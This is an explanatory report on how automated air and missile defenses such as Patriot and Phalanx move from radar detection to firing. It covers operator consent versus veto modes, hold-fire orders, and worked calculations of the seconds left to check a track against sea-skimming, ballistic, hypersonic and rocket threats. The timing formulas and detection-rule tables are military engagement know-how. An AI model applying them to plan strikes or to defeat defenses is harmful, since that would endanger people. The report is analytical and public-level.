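# Engagement Delays and Hold-Fire Windows in Automatic Air and Counterfire Defenses

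## How an automatic defense gets from detection to firing

An automatic air defense uses its own sensors to find incoming aircraft, missiles, rockets or shells and can fire on them without a person pressing a button. One example is Patriot, a U.S. Army system of radar, control station and missile launchers that entered service in 1984 and fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Another is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the U.S. Navy developed in the late 1970s against anti-ship missiles. The Army uses a land-based version against rockets, artillery and mortar rounds. Armies also use radar to direct counterfire, which is fire at the weapon that launched an attack rather than at the incoming projectile.

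Automatic defenses can fire on a target that is not there or is not hostile. One safeguard is time. A delay before firing, a firing mode that needs someone's consent, or an order to stop may give a person or another sensor the chance to reject the false target.

*The Human Side of Automation*, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory primer (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), traces the automation to the long-range bomber threat of the 1950s. Earlier gun crews found targets by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Guided missiles cost too much to use that way, so commanders had to pick the battery best placed to fire one missile, or at most two, at each bomber. They also had to keep the missiles from hitting friendly fighters sent up against the same raid. Computers at first passed along the data for these decisions and later recommended what to do; the Army's Missile Minder system could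 generate the commands for an air battle. Patriot put some of that logic into the weapon itself, and the crew's work changed from operating a weapon to supervising a process.

### One missile, eight steps

Suppose a cruise missile is flying at 250 meters per second toward an airfield, and a missile battery guards the airfield.

1. The radar detects something. An echo comes back from the missile, and its delay gives the distance. One echo proves little, since birds or another transmitter can produce something similar.
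2. The computer forms a track, the record it builds of one object's position and motion from repeated detections. After several echoes the track has a speed and a heading, and the computer can predict where the next echo should fall.
3. Software classifies the track. It compares speed, height and path with those of known kinds of object: an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's own transmissions.
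4. The battery checks IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The cruise missile gives no answer. Neither does a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder or the wrong code, so a reply is good evidence of a friend and silence is weak evidence of an enemy.
5. A person or the software decides whether to fire, under rules about what counts as hostile.
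6. A launcher fires an interceptor.
7. The battery guides the interceptor toward the point where the two paths should cross. Some interceptors finish the job with a seeker of their own. Patriot's PAC-3 missile does, and it destroys its target by hitting it.
8. The battery assesses the result. If the track flies on and there is still time, it can fire again.

IFF is only one way to identify an aircraft. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) distinguishes positive identification, which is based on what the object looks like, what it emits and whether it answers the IFF challenge, from procedural identification, which is based on where, when, how high and in what direction it flies. A returning friendly aircraft that strays from its assigned route can therefore fail procedural identification but pass positive identification. Units generally combine the two methods.

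### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

The modes differ at step 5, where a system in semi-automatic mode prepares the engagement but fires only if a person consents, while a system in automatic mode fires unless a person stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, makes the same distinction for that system in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In both modes the radar and its software detect and classify the object, so even an operator who must consent to firing starts from a track that is already labeled. The operator adds outside information and context.

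Engineers often describe a person as "in the loop" when the system needs their consent and "on the loop" when they can only intervene. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) formally defines both arrangements. In the model, they differ only in whether the operator must act to carry out a choice or can stay passive. The operator makes the final decision in both, and can even order an attack on something the machine has classified as noise.

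This difference matters when the operator does nothing, perhaps because of a distraction, a second alarm, or a display that takes a few seconds to understand. Hesitation leaves a real missile unopposed in semi-automatic mode, but lets a mistaken shot go ahead in automatic mode.

One of the prime contractor's systems engineers told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot works in lower, busier and more ambiguous airspace, where by Hawley's account the risk of a wrong classification is considerably greater. The automatic mode survived anyway because a ballistic missile leaves too little time, and requires too many calculations, for a person to take part in each step.

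### A scale with a veto in the middle

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report is the source of a ten-level division of labor between operator and computer, which Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, reproduce in a study of drone control. In paraphrase:

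| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accept or reject it, then act |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approve, or nothing happens |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time for a veto | Veto, or it happens |
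| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program so determines | Perhaps learn of it |
| 10 | Acts alone | Nothing |

Semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 5, which Cummings and Mitchell call management by consent. Automatic mode corresponds to level 6, management by exception, provided the crew has time to use its veto. At level 6 in their simulator, one person supervised four armed drones, and the computer armed and fired the weapons whenever the preset rules allowed. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a colored box appeared beside that drone's timeline, and the operator could use the box to cancel it.

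Level 6 is an earlier, formal version of the hold-fire window, the interval between the system's declaring a threat and its firing, in which someone can still stop the engagement. A designer can lengthen that window with a built-in delay, a wait that the software or the rules impose before firing, whatever the operator does. The scale doesn't specify how long the operator must have to veto, though in air defense that time largely determines whether a veto is possible. A system that allows half a second meets the definition of level 6, but in practice it works at level 7, because nobody can read a display, doubt it and press a button that quickly.

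The scale is a rough vocabulary. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan later explained it was never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". A single number also doesn't show which steps are automated. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a refinement that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000, with four separate stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode is heavily automated in the first two stages but needs the operator's consent to fire. The operator can block a bad shot by withholding consent, but can't correct a wrong classification without some independent way to check it.

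Hawley and colleagues use another of Sheridan's distinctions, between sharing control (person and computer handle different parts of the work at the same time) and trading it (one backs up or replaces the other). An operator who switches Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic to meet a ballistic missile is trading control. The practical difficulty in trading control is deciding when to hand it over and when to take it back.

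The same choice between consent and exception exists one level up, between a battery and its headquarters. Under what the U.S. Army calls centralized control, a higher headquarters must authorize each engagement, while under decentralized control it watches and steps in by exception. The Army calls a unit's operation "autonomous" when the unit has lost all communication with its superiors and decides under the last rules it received, whether or not its weapons are automated.

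### Two kinds of spurious track

A spurious track is a track of something that does not exist, or of a real object that the system has wrongly labeled as a threat. Patriot produced one of each kind during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and each error led to the loss of a friendly aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which the system misclassified as an anti-radiation missile. In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battery fired at it. In Hawley's reconstruction, the PAC-3 interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected meeting point, picked up a U.S. Navy F-18 that happened to be there, and destroyed it.

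A few more seconds of observation can expose a false track caused by interference, because interference is unlikely to imitate a plausible flight path for long and a second radar somewhere else may show empty sky. The Tornado was a real aircraft with the wrong label, so a second radar would only have confirmed that an object was there. A longer look at its speed and path might have corrected the label, but an IFF reply, a flight schedule, or word from the air controllers would have been better evidence. A delay helps against a mislabeled aircraft mainly if someone uses it to get that evidence.

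### Where the time can go

An automatic defense can delay at three points between detection and firing. The first is before the system declares a threat, when the software can require more detections, or a second sensor's agreement, to accept a track as hostile. This delay requires no action from the crew, but it leaves them less time later.

The second is between declaration and launch, the hold-fire window proper.

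The third comes after launch, while the crew can still abort the interceptor. Checking the target at this point does not delay the defense against a real missile, because the interceptor is already on its way. If the target proves false, the defense loses one interceptor. The interval may be very short, though, and a gun such as Phalanx has no such interval because its shells can't be recalled. Opinions also differ on how much to expect of the crew at this point. After the loss of the F-18, an Army board found that the officer directing the battle had had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers that finding a clear case of hindsight bias.

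U.S. doctrine gives the orders that stop an engagement exact meanings, which ordinary English doesn't convey. Hold fire is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting. It is mainly meant to protect friendly and neutral aircraft. Cease fire and cease engagement are two names for a weaker order, which stops the firing sequence against a designated target. The unit may keep tracking the target, and missiles already in flight continue, so a crew that discovers its mistake after launch needs to order hold fire instead. Commanders normally order cease fire to keep two weapons from engaging the same track.

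Patriot and the Army's longer-range ballistic missile defense, THAAD, accept a further order called engage hold. It keeps a system in automatic mode from automatically engaging one specified target. This order also does not stop missiles already in flight.

Fire control orders deal with engagements case by case. A weapons control status is a standing rule for an area and a period, and there are three:

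- Weapons free: units may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight, the normal status: units may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defense or on the order of a proper higher authority.

Weapons hold, which restricts a unit in advance, is easy to confuse with hold fire, which stops a shot. The weapons control status determines how much must go wrong before a unit may fire on a friendly aircraft. Under weapons free, a silent transponder may be enough. Under weapons tight, someone or something must first classify the aircraft as hostile. All three statuses allow self-defense, so a wrong classification can also make a shot permissible that way. The shot at the Tornado, for example, was permissible as self-defense because the system had classified the aircraft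 as a missile that attacks radars. These definitions follow the Army manual of July 2022, which takes them from joint doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records that a new edition of the joint publication appeared on April 6, 2023, so the newest wording may differ in detail.

Waiting at any stage allows time for an echo, a reply or a radio call that may expose a spurious track, but a real cruise missile gets 250 meters closer to the airfield every second. The latest useful launch is the last moment at which an interceptor can leave and still meet the missile far enough away. The spare time is the interval between the end of the system's own processing and that moment, and a longer delay gives up the interception. Designers and commanders have to decide how much of the spare time to use before anyone knows whether the track is real.

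## How many seconds each kind of attack leaves

Five quantities determine the spare time against a missile that flies straight at the defense:

- D, the distance at which the radar first detects the missile
- r, the closest distance at which an interception is still acceptable
- v, the missile's speed
- u, the interceptor's average speed
- t, the system's reaction time, from first detection until it is ready to fire

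Start a clock at detection. The missile reaches the closest acceptable point after (D − r)/v seconds. The interceptor needs r/u seconds to get there, so it has to leave that much earlier, and the latest useful launch comes at (D − r)/v − r/u. The system isn't ready to fire until t seconds have passed. What remains is the spare time:

spare time = (D − r)/v − r/u − t

If the result is negative, a defense that fires the instant it is ready will still meet the missile too close.

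An extra kilometer of detection range gives the defense 3.3 more seconds against a missile flying at 300 meters per second, but only half a second more against one flying at 2,000. Cutting the reaction time by one second adds one second at any missile speed. Intercepting the missile farther out leaves less time, because the missile reaches the interception point sooner and the interceptor takes longer to get there.

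The formula assumes constant speeds, a straight path and a single shot. A crew that wants time for a second shot has less to spare.

### The radar horizon

Against a low-flying missile, the curve of the Earth usually limits D. A radar at height h can see the surface out to a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by using four thirds of the true radius. The missile's own height adds a second term of the same form. With heights in meters, the greatest distance at which a radar at height h1 can see a missile at height h2 is about

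4.12(√h1 + √h2) kilometers.

A radar 16 meters up could see a cruise missile flying 50 meters above flat ground from about 46 kilometers away. If the missile is heading toward an airfield at 250 meters per second, the system reacts in 10 seconds, the interceptor averages 600 meters per second, and the interception has to happen at least 2 kilometers away, the spare time is about 160 seconds. A ridge that hides the missile until it is 10 kilometers away cuts the spare time to 19 seconds.

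### Sea-skimming missiles

A sea-skimming missile is an anti-ship missile that flies a few meters above the water, so it stays below the radar horizon until late in its approach. It may go undetected until it is very close to the target, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001).

In an illustrative case, the ship's radar is at a height of 16 meters and the missile is at 4 meters. The square roots of these heights are 4 and 2, so the radar detects the missile at about 24.7 kilometers. The other values are the same as in the airfield example: r = 2 kilometers, u = 600 meters per second, and t = 10 seconds.

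| Missile speed | Time to reach 2 km | Interceptor's flight | Reaction time | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 75.7 s | 3.3 s | 10 s | 62 s |
| 900 m/s | 25.2 s | 3.3 s | 10 s | 12 s |
| 2,000 m/s | 11.4 s | 3.3 s | 10 s | −2 s |

With these values the spare time runs out at about 1,700 meters per second, or Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound).

The assumed values are plausible but slightly favor the defense. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) modeled a hypothetical surface-to-air system with a reaction time of 8 seconds. Older ship-launched interceptors were slower than 600 meters per second. The National Research Council gave Sea Sparrow, long the standard NATO missile for ship self-defense, an average speed of 350 meters per second. At that speed, the interceptor would need another 2.4 seconds here.

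*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) gives 15 seconds as the typical time for a manual decision. Its authors worked on the U.S. Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's sensors and weapons under automatic rules. In the illustrative case, there are 15 seconds to spare only if the missile flies slower than about 800 meters per second. The paper's own example uses harsher conditions than the table. The horizon is 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometers) away and the missile covers half a nautical mile per second, so it hits the ship 20 seconds after it appears. With r, u and t as above, the spare time is between 4 and 5 seconds. The paper concludes that the system had to have an automatic mode, and accepts that this brings a chance of a false engagement "with little or no time for intervention".

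Real missiles fall on both sides of that line. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of about 1,100 kilometers per hour, or 306 meters per second, for the cruise missiles of the Houthis, the Yemeni militia that began attacking Red Sea shipping in 2023. That is close to the slowest case in the table. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2008) wrote that the Russian SS-N-27B ends its flight at Mach 3, about 20 feet above the sea, and covers the last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds. That speed and time don't quite agree, since 10 statute miles in 20 seconds is nearer Mach 2.4. If the missile held its final speed all the way from the horizon, the same ship would have roughly 11 to 17 seconds to spare, depending on which figure is right.

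Detection at the horizon is also a best case. Near a coast, echoes from land and unusual atmospheric conditions can hide a missile already in line of sight. Ousborne warned in 1993 that the combination of clutter near land and sea-skimming missiles could overburden many of the Navy's existing sensors. The ship loses 1.1 seconds for each kilometer that a missile flying at 900 meters per second travels undetected.

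Warning can also come before the missile is visible, because the aircraft that launches it flies higher. In 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. According to a timeline on the naval-history blog Station HYPO, the first missile left the aircraft 22.5 nautical miles away, two minutes before impact. At that average speed, a missile flying 4 meters above the water would be below the horizon of a radar at 16 meters for about the first 50 seconds. The crew could have started responding when the aircraft turned toward them, but the team in the ship's combat information center missed the turn.

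### Short-range ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile climbs high enough for radar to detect it much farther away than a sea-skimmer, but it arrives fast. Its speed changes along the arc, so it is simpler to replace (D − r)/v with the missile's flight time from detection to the interception point.

Patriot crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage the FROG-7, a short-range Soviet-designed missile that Iraq fired in 2003, according to a U.S. Army command's history of the war summarized in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. If, for example, the interceptor flies for 15 seconds and the system needs 10, at most 65 seconds are left, and fewer if the radar picks up the missile late. The Army noted that commanders had to make rapid firing decisions, and it recommended considering more senior officers for Patriot batteries.

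Red Sea crews described less time. In a February 2024 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said that a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile travels at about Mach 5 and that a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, said the ship can detect such a missile one to two minutes before it arrives. The Palestine Chronicle quotes Cooper, also from a CBS interview, as saying that the missile takes about 75 seconds from launch to impact, which would fit a launch from fairly close range.

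So the captain gets between about 8 and 25 percent of the warning time. Neither officer explained where the rest goes, but tracking, classification and the interceptor's flight must take much of it. The figure of 9 to 15 seconds is the closest this report has to a measurement of spare time for any threat, and it comes from people who had used it. By then, four American warships in the area, including *Mason*, had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles.

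### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic weapons fly at Mach 5 or more. A rocket launches a glide vehicle, which then glides through the upper atmosphere, while a hypersonic cruise missile runs its engine for most of the flight. Ballistic missiles also reach these speeds, but a glide vehicle stays lower and can turn.

An attacker's height affects the time left as much as its speed does. The 2,000-meter-per-second row in the sea-skimming table is a limiting case, because thick air near the surface heats and slows anything moving that fast. A glider at an illustrative height of 30 kilometers comes into line of sight of a 16-meter-high radar at about 730 kilometers. Few air-defense radars can detect a small object that far away, so the radar's power, rather than the Earth's curve, sets D.

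Suppose the defense has to intercept at least 20 kilometers away, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 meters per second and a reaction time of 10 seconds. If the radar detects the glider at 300 kilometers, close to the reference range in the National Academies model, the spare time is 110 seconds for a glider traveling at 2,000 meters per second and 63 seconds for one at 3,000. If the radar detects it at 100 kilometers, the spare time drops to 10 seconds at the lower speed, and at the higher speed the defense is slightly too late. A glider can also turn late, so the crew may not know which place it threatens until much of this time has passed.

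Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, expect hypersonic weapons to reduce decision time toward zero. They still prefer that a person consent to each action, except where almost no time remains. They give no figures. By the calculation above, the exception would apply to missiles detected late, not to all hypersonic missiles.

Combat has shown that some of these missiles leave enough time for an interception. *Patriot*, a reference page by the Washington research institute CSIS, records that a Patriot battery in Ukraine intercepted a Russian Kinzhal over Kyiv on May 4, 2023, and that the Ukrainian Air Force reported intercepting six more on May 16. The Kinzhal is an aeroballistic missile, which is launched from an aircraft and follows a largely ballistic path, so these interceptions are weaker evidence about gliders.

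### Rockets and mortars

Rockets and mortar shells are comparatively slow, but they are fired from close range. A projectile launched at 45 degrees, coasting without air resistance over level ground, stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is now its range and g is gravitational acceleration. That gives 29 seconds for a mortar shell fired from 4 kilometers away and 45 seconds for a rocket fired from 10 kilometers. Air resistance and a rocket's burn change these times somewhat, and a flatter shot arrives much sooner.

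This estimate for a gun defending the target assumes that the radar takes 5 seconds to pick up the projectile, the system takes another 10 to react, and the gun must hit the projectile at 1 kilometer, a distance its shells cover in 1 second. The mortar shell crosses the 1-kilometer line about 5 seconds before impact, which leaves a margin of roughly 8 seconds. The rocket leaves about 26. Cutting the reaction time to 5 seconds adds 5 seconds to both margins, so the margin for a mortar depends heavily on how fast the software works.

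The land-based Phalanx does this job for the Army. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the Navy center that tests these guns, describes such weapons as built to respond automatically, faster than a person can.

### Seconds from impact: USS *Gravely*

On January 30, 2024, a Houthi anti-ship missile got within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. A senior defense official confirmed this to Navy Times (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At the speed Tollast gives for Houthi cruise missiles, the missile was about six seconds from hitting the ship.

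It was the first time in the campaign that an American warship had to use its Phalanx. TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* cites CNN's report that destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more. The official declined to say why the ship's longer-range interceptors had not stopped this missile, but denied that the Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

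A radar 16 meters up that detected a missile like this at the horizon would have had it in view for about 75 seconds before it came within a nautical mile, so the missile's speed doesn't explain the close call. The radar may have picked it up late, the crew may have taken time to identify it, or an earlier shot may have missed. Without an explanation from the Navy, outsiders can't tell whether *Gravely* ever had time to spare.

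Once a missile is within Phalanx's range, there is almost no time to delay firing. The National Research Council put the gun's range at 5 kilometers down to 300 meters, with low effectiveness beyond a few kilometers and inside half a kilometer. A missile flying at 306 meters per second travels from 5 kilometers to half a kilometer away in about 15 seconds, and one flying at 900 meters per second does so in 5. In that time, the gun has to track the missile, fire, track its shells and correct its aim.

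The figures marked "calculated" in the table depend on the assumptions above and could easily be off by several seconds for a particular ship or battery.

| Attack | Warning or flight time | Spare time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 82 s from horizon to ship | 62 s | Calculated |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s | 27 s from horizon to ship | 12 s | Calculated |
| Sea-skimming missile, about 930 m/s, shorter horizon | 20 s from horizon to ship | 4 to 5 s | Warning from Prengaman and colleagues; spare time calculated |
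| Sea-skimming missile, 2,000 m/s | 12 s from horizon to ship | None | Calculated |
| FROG-7 ballistic missile | About 90 s to detect and engage | At most 65 s | Warning from the Arms Control Association; spare time calculated |
| Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile, about Mach 5 | 60 to 120 s | 9 to 15 s for the captain's decision | Officers' statements in Rev |
| Hypersonic glider, 2,000 m/s, detected at 300 km | 150 s | 110 s | Calculated |
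| Hypersonic glider, 2,000 m/s, detected at 100 km | 50 s | 10 s | Calculated |
| Rocket from 10 km | 45 s in flight | 26 s | Calculated |
| Mortar shell from 4 km | 29 s in flight | 8 s | Calculated |

### Raising the radar

Increasing detection range helps most against a sea-skimming missile, because the radar is usually low and the horizon close. Boord and Hoffman point out in a missile defense textbook that quadrupling a radar's height doubles the distance to its own horizon. Raising the ship's radar from 16 to 64 meters lets it detect the missile at 41 kilometers, which increases the spare time from 12 seconds to 30 if the missile flies at 900 meters per second.

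A ship can't easily carry a radar that high because size and weight limit what can go near the top of a mast. The highest positions tend to go to smaller, lighter radars. On land, a hilltop can provide the height, but it makes the radar easier for the enemy to spot.

An aircraft, helicopter or tethered balloon can carry a radar higher than a mast can. From 400 meters, a radar can see the same missile at about 91 kilometers, and the spare time at 900 meters per second rises to about 85 seconds, enough for the 15-second manual decision and a good deal of checking. From 8,000 meters, the horizon extends to about 377 kilometers, but at such distances the radar's power and the echoes from the sea are likely to limit detection more than the Earth's curve does.

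The ship gets the 85 seconds only if the radar aircraft is in the air when the missile comes and the ship can fire on the aircraft's track. If it can't fire on that track, the crew can use the early warning to wake people up and check flight schedules, but has to wait for the ship's own radar before launching. Warrior Maven, a trade publication, describes a U.S. Navy airborne relay that passes the track to a ship with the Aegis combat system, which can then launch an SM-6 interceptor before the ship's own radar can detect the missile. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, also says the SM-6 can engage targets over the horizon with this support. Bath adds that aircraft carriers and amphibious ships generally have only self-defense weapons, so they depend on an escort for such engagements.

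### Sharing tracks

Another ship or battery may detect the missile first because it is in a different place. A shared track can also cover a direction the local radar isn't scanning. The Patriot radars used in 2003 scan only a limited sector, and for a missile approaching from outside it, the battery's own D is effectively zero. In October 2019, the Army ordered the first six units of LTAMDS, a successor with all-round coverage.

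Networks deliver shared data with different delays, biases and gaps, as Bath explains, and the combat system has to reconcile them into one picture. If a report on a missile flying at 900 meters per second arrives one second late, the missile's plotted position will be off by 900 meters unless the computer extrapolates correctly. Most weapons also need a better track than surveillance does, with more frequent updates and a larger share of the radar's time. Intelligence sources may identify the attacker early but still be too slow or imprecise to guide a shot.

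A Patriot test in February 2020 failed at this kind of handover. The battery launched two PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the longer-range version of PAC-3, using track data from the THAAD missile defense system. According to CSIS, a software error kept their seekers from starting to search for the target in the last phase of flight. The Army repeated the test successfully that October. In December 2019, it had also shot down two cruise missiles with Patriot missiles using IBCS, a command network that lets a battery fire on data from other sensors.

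Networking gives the crew more time to avoid false engagements, but it can also cause them. Prengaman and colleagues name extra, incorrect or redundant tracks of a real threat as one source of false engagements, and associate these tracks with joining several systems together. A second radar whose position or timing is slightly off can turn one missile into two tracks, and the crew must then use some of the added seconds to decide whether the second missile exists.

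When the network works, a crew can keep approving fire for longer before switching to automatic mode. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) retells a fictional night battle that the system's developers wrote to explain the Ship Self-Defense System. Netted sensors identify a hostile aircraft as it launches missiles at an amphibious group. The officers evaluate the targets, engage first in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic only for the last kills. One ship outside the tactical data link survives because its own system reacts automatically. The scenario is evidence of what the developers intended, not of what crews achieve.

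### Faster interceptors and faster processing

A faster interceptor hardly helps against a fast missile at close range. In the sea-skimming case the interceptor flies for only 3.3 seconds, so even unlimited speed could add no more than that. Cutting the reaction time from 10 seconds to 5 would add more. Whitely calls reaction time "the critical driver" in ship self-defense against the most advanced threats.

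A faster interceptor saves more time when the intercept is farther from the ship. Suppose the crew wants to intercept the 300-meter-per-second missile at 13 kilometers, about the eight miles at which destroyers had been stopping Houthi missiles before the *Gravely* incident. An interceptor flying at 600 meters per second needs almost 22 seconds to get there, which leaves the crew about 7 seconds to spare. An interceptor twice as fast leaves 18 seconds. If the missile flies at 900 meters per second and the ship relies on its own radar, neither interceptor can get there in time.

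Faster processing is limited in a different way, because the software needs part of the reaction time t to collect repeated detections. A designer can shorten t by accepting fewer detections, which gives the crew more seconds but makes the track less reliable. Faster computers, launchers and data links avoid that drawback, but they can shorten only the part of t that isn't spent collecting detections.

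A defense can also gain time by intercepting a missile closer in. If the ship intercepts the 900-meter-per-second missile half a kilometer away, with a gun whose shells average 1,000 meters per second, the spare time grows from 12 seconds to about 16. At that distance, though, fragments of the broken-up missile may still reach the ship.

### Lasers

A laser beam arrives at once, so r/u drops out of the formula, but the beam has to stay on one spot long enough to burn through or set off the warhead. If that takes 5 seconds, the laser has to start 5 seconds before the missile reaches 2 kilometers. Against the 900-meter-per-second missile, that leaves 10 seconds of spare time, compared with 12 for the interceptor. At this range, a laser leaves more spare time than the interceptor only if it needs less than 3.3 seconds on the target.

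A crew can switch a laser beam off partway through an engagement and aim again without using up a missile. However, cloud, dust and sea spray weaken the beam, and one laser can deal with only one target at a time. Lasers are therefore more promising against drones, which are slow and thinly built, than against supersonic missiles.

In September 2025 Kunstmann listed laser weapons among the roles the Navy had adapted Phalanx for. Another adaptation, SeaRAM, puts a launcher for the short-range Rolling Airframe Missile on the Phalanx mount and uses the gun's sensors to direct it. SeaRAM reaches farther than the gun, so the ship can try to hit an incoming missile earlier. Like the gun, though, it has to wait for the missile to cross the horizon unless another sensor detects it first.

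### Outer layers

Most large warships can engage a missile more than once, first with long-range interceptors, then with shorter-range ones, and finally with a gun, jamming or decoys. Each layer has its own deadline. Against the 300-meter-per-second missile, the crew in the example has about 7 seconds to launch if it wants to intercept at 13 kilometers, or 62 seconds if it gives up that shot and intercepts at 2 kilometers.

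The value of that shot depends on how good each layer is. Bath gives a simple formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid of N when there are L layers, each with the same chance p of stopping any one missile:

chance of stopping the whole raid = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N

If each layer has a 70 percent chance of stopping each missile, one layer stops all five missiles in a raid 17 percent of the time, two layers 62 percent, and three layers 87 percent. A crew with three layers that holds fire through the first to get a better look at the target therefore lowers its chance of stopping the whole raid from 87 to 62 percent. With four layers, waiting through the first lowers the chance by less, because three layers remain.

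The outer layers also use up expensive missiles. By February 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 standard missiles in the Red Sea, at up to $4 million each, according to Rev's transcript of a *60 Minutes* report. A commander who lets a doubtful track come closer may save a missile. Bath explains that certainty about a target's identity tends to grow as the target approaches and the sensors collect more measurements, so decisions at the inner layers are based on better evidence but leave less time to act.

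Bath's formula treats the layers as independent, which is more likely to be true if each uses a different technology. A late detection breaks this assumption. If the radar first detects the 300-meter-per-second missile at 10 kilometers, the chance to take the 13-kilometer shot has already passed, and the spare time for the 2-kilometer shot falls from 62 seconds to 13.

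## Waiting for more sensor evidence before declaring a threat

Part of a defense system's reaction time is a deliberate wait in the software. When the radar first detects something, the computer opens a tentative track and checks for more detections at predicted positions. Operators don't see tentative tracks, according to *Track Initiation*, a teaching page on radartutorial.eu. This keeps many false tracks off the screen but delays the first report of a real object. The crew can't use these seconds for its own checks because the display doesn't show the object yet.

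### Counting detections

The most common test for a new track is an m-of-n rule, under which the software confirms the track once at least m of the last n looks have produced a detection that fits it. A look is one pass of the radar beam over the object's expected position. radartutorial.eu gives three of five as typical. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026), which models a radar with limited time to allocate, uses three of four. It counts a detection only if it falls within a set distance of the track. A detection, a miss and then two more detections confirm the track, while a detection followed by two misses erases the record.

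Suppose that at each look noise has a 10 percent chance of producing a fitting detection and a real missile has a 90 percent chance, and that the looks are independent. Three detections in three looks then happen 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, of the time for noise and 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the time for the missile. For any other rule, add up the chances of every outcome with at least m detections:

chance of confirmation = sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

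Here p is the chance of a detection on each look, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k detections among n looks. Under a three-of-five rule, the probability that noise produces exactly three detections is 0.0081, exactly four 0.00045, and all five 0.00001, so the total chance that noise meets the rule is 0.86 percent.

| Rule | Noise confirmed | Real missiles confirmed | Earliest and latest look |
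|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Over 99.99% | 1 and 5 |
| Three of three | 0.10% | 73% | 3 |
| Three of four | 0.37% | 95% | 3 and 4 |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 99.1% | 3 and 5 |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 92% | 4 and 5 |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 99.9% | 5 and 9 |

A rule that requires detections in three of five looks confirms more than eight times as much noise as one that requires three of three, but it misses fewer than 1 missile in 100, while the stricter rule misses more than 1 in 4. A missile that fails the stricter rule may still pass a few looks later, because the software keeps counting the latest looks. The usual drawback of a strict rule is therefore a late track.

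Under the three-of-five rule, 73 percent of missiles pass at the third look, 22 percent at the fourth and 4 percent at the fifth. If a rotating radar looks every two seconds, the two extra looks take four seconds. That is half the 8-second margin calculated earlier for a mortar shell, and a third of the 12 seconds for a sea-skimming missile at 900 meters per second. A radar that steers its beam electronically can look again in a fraction of a second, so two more looks take almost no time. But they may add little evidence, because whatever caused a false echo may still be there a tenth of a second later.

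The table understates how often noise passes each rule, because a tracker starts counting only after a first detection, and noise that has already produced one needs fewer further detections to pass. Of 1,000 noise echoes that open a tentative track, about 10 pass a three-of-three rule and about 52 pass a three-of-five rule. Most of these won't move like a missile, so the classification step should discard them, but until then they take up tracking capacity. The 2026 radar model has a fixed number of places for tracks and fills them in order of arrival, so under a loose rule a real missile could have to wait for a noise track to end.

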